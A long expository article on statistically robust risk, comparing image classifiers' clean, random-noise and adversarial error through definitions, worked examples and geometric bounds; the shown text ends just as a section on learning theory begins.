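# Statistically robust risk: how a neural network's error under random input corruption differs from its clean and worst-case error

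## Clean, random-noise and worst-case risk defined

Statistically robust risk (SRR) is a classifier's average loss when random noise corrupts its inputs. Two older measures are natural risk, the average loss on clean inputs, and adversarial risk, the average loss when an adversary changes each input in the most damaging way allowed. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, proposed the SRR for situations where the disturbance comes from something like an imperfect sensor rather than an adversary. The three measures can differ widely for the same network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network that Wang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 92.9% of clean test images correctly and 89.4% of mildly noisy ones. When an attack algorithm chose the changes, within the same size limit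 as the noise, the network classified none correctly.

### Losses, perturbations and three formulas

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A loss function L compares the classifier's output with the true label y and returns a penalty. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so it gives a training algorithm no slope to use. Neural network training therefore usually relies on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the true label.

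The perturbation set, Δ, contains every change an adversary may make to an input. For images, Δ is usually an L-infinity ball of radius ε, which lets the adversary move each pixel value up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Ordinary image files store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each of an image's 3,072 values move up to eight steps either way, a change most people would struggle to see.

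A perturbation distribution, written p(·|x), describes how to draw a randomly corrupted copy x′ of the input x. For example, x′ can be drawn uniformly from the L-infinity ball around x, or made by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel. The distribution may depend on the input. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of camera noise that grows in the darker parts of a picture.

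With E for the average over input–label pairs from the source of the data, the three risks are:

Natural risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Adversarial risk = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

SRR = E[ mean over x′ from p(·|x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

Natural risk is a special case of the SRR. When uniform noise has radius ε = 0, every draw x′ equals x, so the inner mean is L(f(x), y) and the third formula becomes the first. (A distribution with all its weight on one point is called a Dirac measure.) Under the 0-1 loss, the SRR also approaches natural risk as ε shrinks to zero, provided that almost no inputs lie exactly on a boundary between two labels. Any other input has a neighbourhood where the predicted label stays constant, and noise that fits inside that neighbourhood can't change the prediction.

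Wang and colleagues interpret the same formula another way in their proofs. Drawing an input and then adding noise to it is equivalent to drawing an input from a noisy version of the data distribution, so the SRR is the natural risk on noisy data. Adversarial risk can't be rewritten this way using a data distribution fixed in advance, because the worst change to an image depends on the network classifying it.

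With the 0-1 loss, the SRR is the error under noise, which is the share of noisy inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Wang and colleagues call this the total statistical robustness metric, or TSRM. Their formula for the TSRM counts errors, but their results table lists the percentage correct, so a "TSRM" of 92.4% in the table is an error under noise of 7.6%.

### From one input to a whole network

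Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trace the practice of adding noise to training inputs to work by Holmström and Koistinen in 1992. Later work used noise to evaluate trained classifiers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined robustness to random uniform noise alongside adversarial robustness. Roughly, they fixed an acceptable failure level and measured how large the noise could be before a classifier exceeded it. The SRR instead fixes the noise and measures how often the classifier fails.

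Statistically robust risk derives directly from a measure that Webb, Rainforth and colleagues devised for a single input in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They started from formal verification, which tries to prove that no input in some region makes a network violate a stated property. One of their motivating cases was a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft, where a violation corresponds to a collision. They objected that verification gives only a yes or a no, so the result is "no" whether counterexamples are everywhere or extremely rare. A self-driving car's vision network will almost certainly fail on some input, yet the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell. They also objected that proving there are no counterexamples takes too much computation for large networks.

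So they replaced the yes-or-no question with a probability. The method needs a property function s, which is zero or more exactly when the network violates the property, and an "input model" p, a distribution over the inputs of interest. The measure is an integral:

I = P( s(X) ≥ 0 ), with X drawn from p

For an image x, the input model might be uniform over a small ball around x. The property function s is then the highest score of any other label minus the score of the label the network gave to x before the noise. When s reaches zero, another label's score has matched the original label's, and the prediction changes. The integral is therefore the chance that one random corruption changes the network's answer on that image. Such changes can be extremely rare, so Webb and colleagues estimated their probability with a specialised sampling method.

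Similar ideas appeared in other papers at about the same time. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) extended existing worst-case certificates to noise with a known distribution. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposed that a network should be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs it would receive in practice.

Wang and colleagues made two changes to the single-input measure. They averaged it over the data, which gives one number for the whole network. They also compared the prediction on the noisy input with the true label, where the earlier measure had used the network's own original prediction. The reason for this second change is easy to see with a network that answers "cat" to everything. Noise never changes its prediction, so on the original measure it is perfectly robust at every input. On ten equally common classes, its error under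 noise is 90%. (Allowing any loss function in place of the 0-1 loss then turned the metric into a risk that a network can be trained to reduce.)

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the field, credits the network-wide measure to the SRR paper but compares the network's output with its original prediction instead of the true label, which the SRR paper uses. Under Zhao's formula, the all-cat network again gets a perfect score because its prediction never changes.

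### What counts as a mistake

The choice between the true label and the original prediction belongs to a wider muddle over the term "adversarial example". Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions. With c(x) for the true label of x, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example under:

- prediction change, if f(x′) ≠ f(x);
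- corrupted instance, if f(x′) ≠ c(x);
- error region, if f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

All three definitions agree when the classifier is right on the original input and the alteration is too small to change the true label. If the classifier is wrong on the original input but the true label stays the same, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions still agree with each other. We can safely assume that shifting a few brightness levels in a photograph of a dog doesn't change its true label.

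The definitions can give very different risks on other problems. Suppose the inputs are strings of random bits, the true label is "yes" exactly when bits 1, 5 and 8 are all 1, and the classifier has learned this rule perfectly. An adversary may flip one bit. In one string in eight, all three bits are 1, and flipping any of them changes the answer to "no". In another three in eight, exactly one of the three is 0, and flipping it changes the answer to "yes". The first two definitions therefore give this classifier an adversarial risk of 50%, even though it never makes a mistake. The error-region definition gives it a risk of zero, which is why Diochnos and colleagues recommend that definition as the default.

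Wang and colleagues chose the corrupted-instance definition because nobody has labels for the altered inputs. They therefore assume that noise doesn't change the true label. This is reasonable for noise of 8/255, but less so for the heaviest noise in their handwritten-digit tests, which changes pixels by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the noise makes a digit unreadable for anybody, the network's answer still counts as an error in the SRR.

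Newer work adds one more convention. Many papers now report probabilistic robustness (PR), the chance that a prediction stays correct under random corruption. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, average PR only over the inputs that the network classified correctly before corruption. This differs from one minus the error under noise, and the conversion is short. Let a be the clean accuracy, r the PR over the initially correct inputs, and s the chance that noise happens to fix an initially wrong one. Then:

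Error under noise = 1 − a·r − (1 − a)·s

A network that gets only 60% of clean inputs right, but still gets all of those right under noise, has a PR of 100%. Its error under noise is 40% if noise never corrects a mistake. *PRBench* leaves out inputs that the network misclassifies when clean, arguing that being "robustly wrong" is not a meaningful kind of robustness. This is a good objection to the prediction-change definition, but a much weaker one to measures that use the true label, since they already count robustly wrong inputs as failures.

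### Tolerance levels, and how the measures bound one another

The failure probability of an input x, written q(x), is the chance that the network mislabels a random corruption of x. The error under noise is the mean of q(x) over the data, which does not show how failures are spread over inputs. Robey and colleagues proposed instead to pick a tolerance ρ, such as 1%, and measure the share of inputs whose failure probability exceeds it. This share is the tolerance-level error at ρ, and one minus the share is the metric they call ProbAcc(ρ).

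Several simple relations tie these quantities together.

Natural (clean) risk is at most adversarial (worst-case) risk, because the perturbation set includes leaving the input unchanged.

**The SRR is at most the adversarial risk if all the noise lies inside the perturbation set.** For any input, the mean loss over a set cannot exceed the largest loss in that set. Averaging over inputs preserves this inequality, whatever the loss function. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* proves the same ordering in terms of accuracy. It also shows that the two measures become equal under the least favourable noise, if the noise distribution can be chosen freely for each input and can put all its weight on the single worst change.

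The condition on the noise matters because Gaussian noise has no maximum size. In one experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Wang and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Robey and colleagues let the adversary change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.3. About 32% of Gaussian draws fall more than one standard deviation from zero, so the chance that all 784 pixels stay within the adversary's limit is about 0.683 to the power 784, or roughly 1 in 10 to the power 130. Practically every noisy image therefore lies outside the perturbation set, and adversarial risk is not an upper bound on the SRR. A classifier that is right everywhere inside the set and wrong everywhere outside it would have zero adversarial risk but an error rate of essentially 100% under this noise.

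**The SRR can be higher or lower than the natural risk.** A classifier that is right at x but wrong at every other point nearby has no clean error at x, yet it fails whenever noise is added. If it is instead wrong only at x, noise always corrects the error. Real networks show milder versions of both cases. When Wang and colleagues applied strong noise to their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, its error rose from 7.1% to 42.4%. A second network, trained with the same noise, had 12.1% error on clean images and 10.1% on noisy ones. Robey and colleagues recorded a larger drop, from 19.3% to 14.5%, on photographs of house numbers for a network trained against a fast one-step attack. A likely explanation for these drops is that such networks are trained only on altered images, so clean ones differ slightly from their training data.

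**Tolerance-level error at ρ is at most the error under noise divided by ρ.** This is an instance of Markov's inequality. Each input that counts toward the tolerance-level error T has a failure probability q(x) above ρ, so these inputs contribute at least ρ·T to the mean of q(x), which is the error under noise. The other inputs contribute zero or more, so the error under noise is at least ρ·T. Dividing by ρ gives the bound.

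**Error under noise is at most the tolerance-level error T plus ρ.** T is the fraction of inputs whose failure probability exceeds the tolerance ρ. Those inputs fail with probability at most 1, and the rest with probability at most ρ. The mean failure probability is therefore at most T + (1 − T)·ρ, which is no more than T + ρ.

When the tolerance ρ is small, these last two bounds show that a low tolerance-level error guarantees a low average error under noise, but the reverse guarantee is weak. If a network's error under noise is 1%, at most 10% of inputs can have a failure probability above 0.1. At ρ = 0.01 the same bound is 100%, which is uninformative. In the other direction, a tolerance-level error of 2% at ρ = 0.01 guarantees an error under noise of at most 3%.

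When the noise stays inside the perturbation set, the tolerance-level error does not exceed the adversarial error at any ρ, because an input with a positive failure probability has at least one bad perturbation for an adversary to find. At a tolerance of zero (ρ = 0), the two errors are nearly the same. Robey and colleagues point out that they can still differ, because an adversary can use a single bad point that random noise hits with probability zero. But if a network's scores vary continuously with the input, a clear mistake is surrounded by a small region of other mistakes. Noise that covers the whole perturbation set will occasionally land in that region, though the region may be far too small to find by sampling.

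### Two networks reading medical scans

Wang and colleagues argue for the SRR with a thought experiment about medical imaging. Scanners are imperfect and differ between hospitals, so a diagnostic network receives images with random noise. Training for adversarial risk might produce a network that classifies 80% of scans correctly under every perturbation but often misclassifies the other 20% under random noise. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it withstands every perturbation on many fewer scans.

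Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested standard networks on images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. A ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly, but its PR was 66.03% when the images were out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. They followed the PRBench protocol, so the PR covers only images that the network classified correctly when clean. By the conversion above, the network's error under motion blur is between 54% and 64%, compared with 9.3% on clean images.

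With its missing numbers filled in, the thought experiment shows how the measures disagree. Neither network makes any clean errors, and all the noise lies inside the perturbation set. Network A makes no errors under any perturbation in the set on 80% of scans, and it errs on half of the noisy draws for each remaining scan. Network B errs on 5% of the noisy draws for every scan.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
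|---|---|---|
| Natural risk (clean error) | 0% | 0% |
| Error under noise | 10% | 5% |
| Adversarial risk (0-1 loss) | 20% | 100% |
| Tolerance-level error, ρ = 0.1 | 20% | 0% |
| Tolerance-level error, ρ = 0.01 | 20% | 100% |

A and B have the same clean accuracy. A's error under noise is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so in a thousand noisy scans A would make about 100 wrong diagnoses, while B would make about 50. An adversary can make A fail only on the vulnerable 20% of scans, but can make B fail on all of them, because every scan has some perturbation that B gets wrong.

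The tolerance measure ranks B ahead at ρ = 0.1, where each of B's scans is within tolerance, and A ahead at ρ = 0.01, where each of B's scans is over it. The ranking switches at exactly 5%, so a regulator who set the tolerance at 4% would reject B on every scan, while one who set it at 5% would accept B on every scan. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object that the tolerance is an extra parameter that somebody has to justify, and here it decides the comparison. They prefer a plain average over inputs and their neighbourhoods, which is close to one minus the error under noise. But an average also involves a judgement, because it treats one scan that fails half the time as no worse than ten scans that each fail 5% of the time, and a hospital might disagree.

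The verdict for B also depends on how often A fails on the vulnerable scans under noise, and the original thought experiment gives no figure beyond "often". If A failed on fewer than a quarter of the noisy draws there, its error under noise would drop below 5% and it would beat B on both the random and the adversarial measure. The example proves that the measures can disagree but doesn't show how frequently they do.

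Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real networks. They compared a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarially altered images with one trained on randomly corrupted images, and estimated the failure probability of each of the 10,000 test images. Both networks had a failure probability of zero on more than 80% of the images. The adversarially trained network was even more polarised than A, with nearly all the remaining images failing every time. In the noise-trained network, many images failed only some of the time, a little like B. The noise-trained network had a lower error under noise (7.6% against 11.9%) but a higher adversarial error (99.8% against 59.9%).

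Most of the noise-trained network's advantage under noise probably comes from its lower error on clean images, rather than from the partly robust images to which they attribute it. Its clean error was 7.8%, compared with 11.9% for the adversarially trained network, whose error under noise was also 11.9%. The gap between the two networks was 4.1 points on clean images and 4.3 points under noise.

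## Evidence from geometry: why random noise misses errors that an adversary finds

The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues classified most noisy images correctly but got every attacked image wrong, with the noise and the attacks held to the same size limit. Even a linear classifier can have a gap like this when its input has thousands of dimensions, and in that case we can calculate it.

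### A linear classifier with 3,072 weights

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total, called the score, is above zero. If an image's true label is "yes" and its score is a positive number t, the classifier stays correct until a change to the image lowers the score by t or more. This t is the image's margin.

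An adversary may move each of the d input values by up to ε. The values contribute to the score separately, so the best attack lowers every value with a positive weight by ε and raises every value with a negative weight by ε. Each move takes ε times the size of its weight off the score. Altogether the adversary can lower the score by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Call this amount the adversary's reach. The attack works on every image whose margin is no larger than the reach.

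Uniform noise also moves each value by at most ε, but the moves are independent of the weights and of one another. A number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has variance ε²/3, so the i-th value contributes wᵢ²ε²/3 to the variance of the score. Variances of independent quantities add up. The noise therefore shifts the score by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation

(ε/√3) · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) = (ε/√3)‖w‖₂

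where ‖w‖₂, the L2 norm, is the ordinary Euclidean length of the list of weights.

With 3,072 weights of size 1, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, the L1 norm is 3,072 and the L2 norm is √3,072, or about 55.4. The adversary's reach is therefore √(3 × 3,072) = 96 times the standard deviation of the noise's effect. At ε = 8/255, the adversary can lower the score by 96.4, while noise typically moves it by about 1.0. Noise changes each value half as much as the adversary does on average, but about half of its changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel.

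Now give the image a margin of half the reach, or 48.2. The adversary succeeds with room to spare. Noise would have to produce a shift of 48 standard deviations, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, limits how often this can happen:

P(noise lowers the score by t or more) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σ(2ε|wᵢ|)² )

Here 2ε|wᵢ| is the width of the interval that contains the i-th contribution. With t = ½ · 3,072ε, the numerator is 3,072²ε²/2 and the denominator is 4 · 3,072ε², so the exponent is −3,072/8 = −384. The failure probability is below exp(−384), or less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁶. If every image in a dataset has this margin, the natural risk is 0, the adversarial risk is 1, and nobody could draw enough noisy samples to expect a single failure.

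The result depends on how many inputs the classifier uses. If it uses only one pixel, the reach is only √3 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations, and with a margin of half the reach the classifier fails on 25% of noisy draws. For general weights, the exponent at half the reach is −(‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)²/8. The squared ratio is effectively a count of the inputs in use, ranging from 1 when only one weight is nonzero to d when all the weights are equal in size. High dimension therefore allows a large gap, which occurs when the classifier combines weak evidence from many inputs.

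Noise causes failures on 1% of draws when the margin is 2.33 standard deviations, because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. With equal weights, this margin is 2.4% of the adversary's reach. An adversary can therefore cause an error on any image with a margin between 2.4% and 100% of its reach, but the classifier is still correct on at least 99% of noisy draws of that image. A classifier with most of its margins in this range would do well under noise and fail under nearly every attack, like the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues.

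Over a small enough region, a neural network's loss changes almost linearly with the input, and the gradient takes the place of the weights in a linear model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, shows that, to a first approximation, the worst rise in loss within an L-infinity ball of radius ε is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, which matches the linear formula. The fast gradient sign method, an early one-step attack, achieves this rise by moving every input value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credits Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) with first attributing adversarial examples to this near-linear behaviour in high dimensions.

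### The square root of the dimension

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* contains a theorem that bounds this gap for linear classifiers. It compares two Euclidean lengths for each input: the length of the shortest change that flips the classifier's answer, and the greatest length at which a change in a random direction flips the answer with probability at most α. For any α below 1/12 and inputs of dimension d, the second length, averaged over inputs, is between √d/√(2 ln(2/α)) and √d/√(1 − 12α) times the average of the first. At α = 1%, the ratio is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d.

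The square root arises because a random change is spread over d dimensions, and only the part pointing straight toward or away from the boundary between the two answers can change the answer. On average, that part has 1/d of the squared length, so a random change of length 1 moves the input about 1/√d toward or away from the boundary. A bell-curve approximation then gives a ratio of √d/2.33 at α = 1%, which is 12.0 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 23.8 for a CIFAR-10 image.

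The same paper reports both lengths for support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, with flat, quadratic and cubic boundaries. The two tasks were telling handwritten 4s from 5s and telling aeroplanes from cars, with every image scaled to length 1.

| Task and boundary | Adversarial length | Random length (α = 1%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, flat | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| Digits, quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
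| Digits, cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| Photographs, flat | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| Photographs, quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Photographs, cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

The flat boundaries match the calculation, and the curved ones are within about 15% of it. The ratios for photographs are rough because the adversarial lengths have only one significant figure. For the flat digit classifier, random noise has to be almost as long as the image before 1% of draws change the answer.

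A made-up task from the paper shows that a perfect classifier can be fragile. Each 50 × 50 image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the vertical images are slightly brighter, with a brightness offset of +0.002 per pixel against −0.002 for the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can't separate the images by the direction of the line, but it can classify them all correctly by adding up the brightness. An adversary can then flip the answer by shifting each pixel by 0.002, a change of total length 0.1. Random changes have to be at least 15 times longer to make the classifier fail 1% of the time. On a 2 × 2 version of the task, a quadratic classifier can use the line's direction instead, and fooling it takes a change of length 0.71 however small the brightness difference is. The size of the smallest change that fools a classifier therefore depends on which feature it uses as well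 as on the dimension.

Some disturbances are partly random and partly adversarial. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, modelled them by picking m random directions and letting the adversary combine only those. On average, the subspace these directions span contains m/d of the squared length of the direction to the boundary. The restricted adversary therefore has √(m/d) of the full slope and must go √(d/m) times as far to reach the boundary. This factor falls from √d for pure noise (m = 1) to 1 for an unrestricted adversary (m = d). An adversary who controls 1% of the directions, or about 31 of CIFAR-10's 3,072, needs only ten times the unrestricted distance, which may still be too small a change to notice.

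For a curved boundary, the result also requires the radius of curvature R to be much larger than d · r/2, where r is the distance to the boundary. A random change has to travel about √d · r to reach the boundary, almost all of it sideways. Over a sideways distance s, the boundary bends away from a flat one by about s²/2R. For s = √d · r, this is d · r²/2R, which must be small compared with r for the result to hold.

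The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues has a condition of this form. They measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against either side of the boundary at the point where the boundary bends most. For m random directions, the ball's radius must be at least 5rd/m times a constant greater than 1. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the radius must be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. When the condition holds for all nearby classes, the ratio of restricted to unrestricted distance is within constant factors of √(d/m).

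Such a ball is hard to measure in a real network, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. These looked nearly flat except at junctions between classes. They also tested the √(d/m) rule on four networks, two of them for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With m ranging from d down to d/100, the measured ratio divided by √(d/m) averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 in every case. They did not test m below d/100, so the results are better evidence for mildly adversarial noise than for pure noise, where the flatness condition is strictest. In a separate demonstration, they changed images only by adding combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. A message too faint to see made a network classify a photograph as a pineapple.

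### Working back from noise errors to adversarial ones

The √d factor also means that if a classifier sometimes fails under heavy noise, it probably has errors very close to the clean image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Suppose a flat boundary is at distance D from an image. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, including the one that leads straight to the boundary, so a noisy copy crosses it with probability Φ(−D/σ). Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. Call this error rate μ. Solving for the distance gives

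D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the dimension d, but the typical length of the noise, σ√d, grows with it. In three dimensions, a typical draw has length 0.17 and is too short to reach the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, its length is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, would alter each value by about one brightness step out of 255, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 steps.

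Lowering the error rate moves the boundary away only slowly, because the tail of a bell curve is thin. Cutting it from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance, from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with noise of σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away.

This is consistent with the linear classifier that practically never failed under noise of ±8/255. Its boundary was at a Euclidean distance of 0.87 from the image, so by the formula, Gaussian noise would make it fail 1% of the time at σ = 0.37, about 20 times the standard deviation of the original noise. For this classifier, random noise must be much larger than the adversary's limit to reveal the nearby errors.

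To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found, for each test image, the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally and with noise, plus an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most of the results were close to the formula's line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, and its errors were further away than the formula predicted from its failures under noise. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than those measured.

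Individual images can be far from the line. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network answered "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time under noise with σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any label found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. This is about a tenth of the distance predicted from the poodle errors, which did not reveal the closer class.

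If error under noise falls as the distance to the nearest error grows, a defence that moves errors farther away should also improve accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had turned out to obstruct the attacker's search without removing the errors, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The link between distance and error is much less regular for corruptions such as blur and fog. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier that averages its predictions over noise, also relies on the relation between Gaussian probabilities and distance.

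### Errors near noisy images

The distance formula is exact only for flat boundaries. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality works for a boundary of any shape, but it concerns the distance from a noisy image to an error. Let E be the set of all points that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ, below one half, be the chance that Gaussian noise around some image lands in E. The median distance from a noisy image to E is then at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the boundary is flat. More generally, the share of noisy images within a distance r of an error is at least

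Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

If a network's error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47. A different design or training method can avoid this only by lowering the error rate in noise.

Adversarial risk, however, is about changes to clean images, and the inequality doesn't limit how far a clean image is from an error. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of 5.54, give or take 0.07, so about 1% of noisy images would be misclassified. A typical noisy image would be only 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image would be 5.71 from one. A flat boundary with the same error rate would be 0.23 from the clean image.

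The clean-image measurements rule out anything like this shell for most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images that Ford and colleagues tested. They also measured the distances from noisy images to errors in five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found that these distances were close to the isoperimetric limit. Adversarial training moved errors further from the noisy CIFAR-10 images, but mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

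An adversarially trained MNIST network was the exception. It withstood small changes to each pixel but did worse than an ordinary network in heavy noise. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When pepper noise overwrote pixels at random with probability 0.2, it classified 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

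Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, which earlier work had noticed in the same network. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can erase small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white. If the threshold is halfway between the two, a change of 0.3 to a black pixel has no effect. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels over the threshold, which would put some 30 or 40 white specks on a typical digit. Thresholding makes the boundary very far from flat, so the formula no longer applies.

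### The price of ignoring rare failures

The tolerance-level error ignores failures on up to a fraction ρ of the perturbations of each input. In Proposition 4.1, Robey and colleagues calculated the effect of this allowance in an idealised problem. The two classes have Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance c from it. The perturbations are uniform over an L2 ball, which contains all changes of Euclidean length up to ε, where ε is less than c. The classifier must be linear.

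When an input is near a flat boundary, the perturbations that cross it fill a cap of the ball. The input passes if the cap holds no more than a share ρ of the ball's volume. Setting a tolerance is therefore equivalent to facing an adversary with a smaller radius v, the distance from the centre of the ball at which a plane cuts off exactly that share. In high dimensions,

v ≈ ε Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

For ρ = 0.01 and d = 3,072, this is 2.33ε/55.4, or about 4.2% of ε. An input needs that margin to survive 99% of the perturbations, about 11% of ε to survive all but one in a billion, and a margin of ε to survive them all.

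Suppose c = 2, ε = 1 and the classes are equally common. The best boundary is midway between the centres, and its clean error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. An adversary in effect moves each centre closer to the boundary by 1, which raises the error to Φ(−1), or 15.9%. A tolerance of 1% moves each centre by only 0.042, which raises the error to 2.5%.

Proposition 4.1 shows that, for any fixed ρ above zero and up to one half, the gap between the best tolerance-level error and the best clean error vanishes at a rate of 1/√d as the dimension d grows. At ρ = 0 the gap does not vanish. When the classes are equally common, the midway boundary is best on all these measures, so the gap comes only from how error is measured, and no clean accuracy is lost. If one class is more common, the best boundary depends on the measure. Optimising for the adversary then reduces clean accuracy somewhat, while optimising for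 a tolerance of 1% reduces it very little in high dimensions.

The vanishing gap also depends on holding ε fixed as a Euclidean length while d increases. Image benchmarks usually fix the change per pixel, so the total length can grow with √d. Uniform noise of ±8/255 then has a standard deviation of 0.018 in every direction, whatever the size of the image. The margin needed for a 1% tolerance stays roughly constant, while the distance an adversary can move the input grows. Random noise is still far easier to withstand than an attack, but its effect no longer vanishes as images get larger.

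### What the idealised distributions leave out

Photographs probably don't spread into every dimension as Gaussian clouds do. Zhao's monograph raises this objection to related theorems, which show that for data on a high-dimensional sphere, even a fairly small region of errors comes close to most points. Real images are not uniform on a sphere, they may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension, and human perception doesn't follow pixel distances. Zhao concludes that such geometry probably can't explain practical adversarial examples on its own.

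Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested the role of this surface, called the data manifold, on images for which they knew the manifold exactly. A program drew curves on a 60 × 60 grid from a list of parameters, and the task was to classify whether a curve crossed itself. They could attack a network by changing either the pixels or the parameters. Changing the parameters always produced a genuine curve whose true label they could recompute.

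Their network, trained on 66 million images, had a clean accuracy of 98.75%. Pixel changes of length 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut this to 12.86%, but the most effective parameter attack left it at 94.8%. The two attacks use different units, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but they led to different kinds of mistakes. Parameter attacks mostly produced curves that people would find ambiguous, while pixel attacks caused blatant errors on easy curves.

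Nearly all the pixel-level errors were therefore off the manifold, where ordinary training gives the network no examples. Kindermans and Staats then added Gaussian noise to the training images, which thickens the manifold in every direction, and roughly 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. This is about what we would expect from the distance formula, since for a flat boundary, an error rate below 3% under noise of σ = 0.08 means the nearest error is more than 0.15 away.

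Noise training did not help Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to a comparable degree, which may be because of the attack's size relative to the noise. The attack on the curves was shorter than two standard deviations of the training noise, whereas an attack on CIFAR-10 can be up to 96 standard deviations long when it has the same per-pixel limit as the noise. Kindermans and Staats also had almost unlimited, perfectly labelled data, but still found robustness harder to achieve as the dimension increased.

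More recent papers agree that dimension matters but disagree about how. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* finds that the set of inputs a network assigns to a class has far fewer dimensions in robust networks. On that view, the problem lies partly in what the network has learned, and training could change it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples consistently became easier to construct in experiments as the input dimension rose. The experiments don't show whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

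## Evidence from learning theory: which risks carry over from training data to new data

The geometric results compare a trained classifier's errors under noise with its errors under attack. But a classifier learns from a limited set of examples, and it usually does better on those than on new inputs. The size of this generalization gap can depend on which risk is measured. Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, and it withstood attacks on 67.3% of the training images but only 40.1% of the test images. Under random noise with the same size limit, it correctly classified 96.3% of the training images and 88.1% of the test images.

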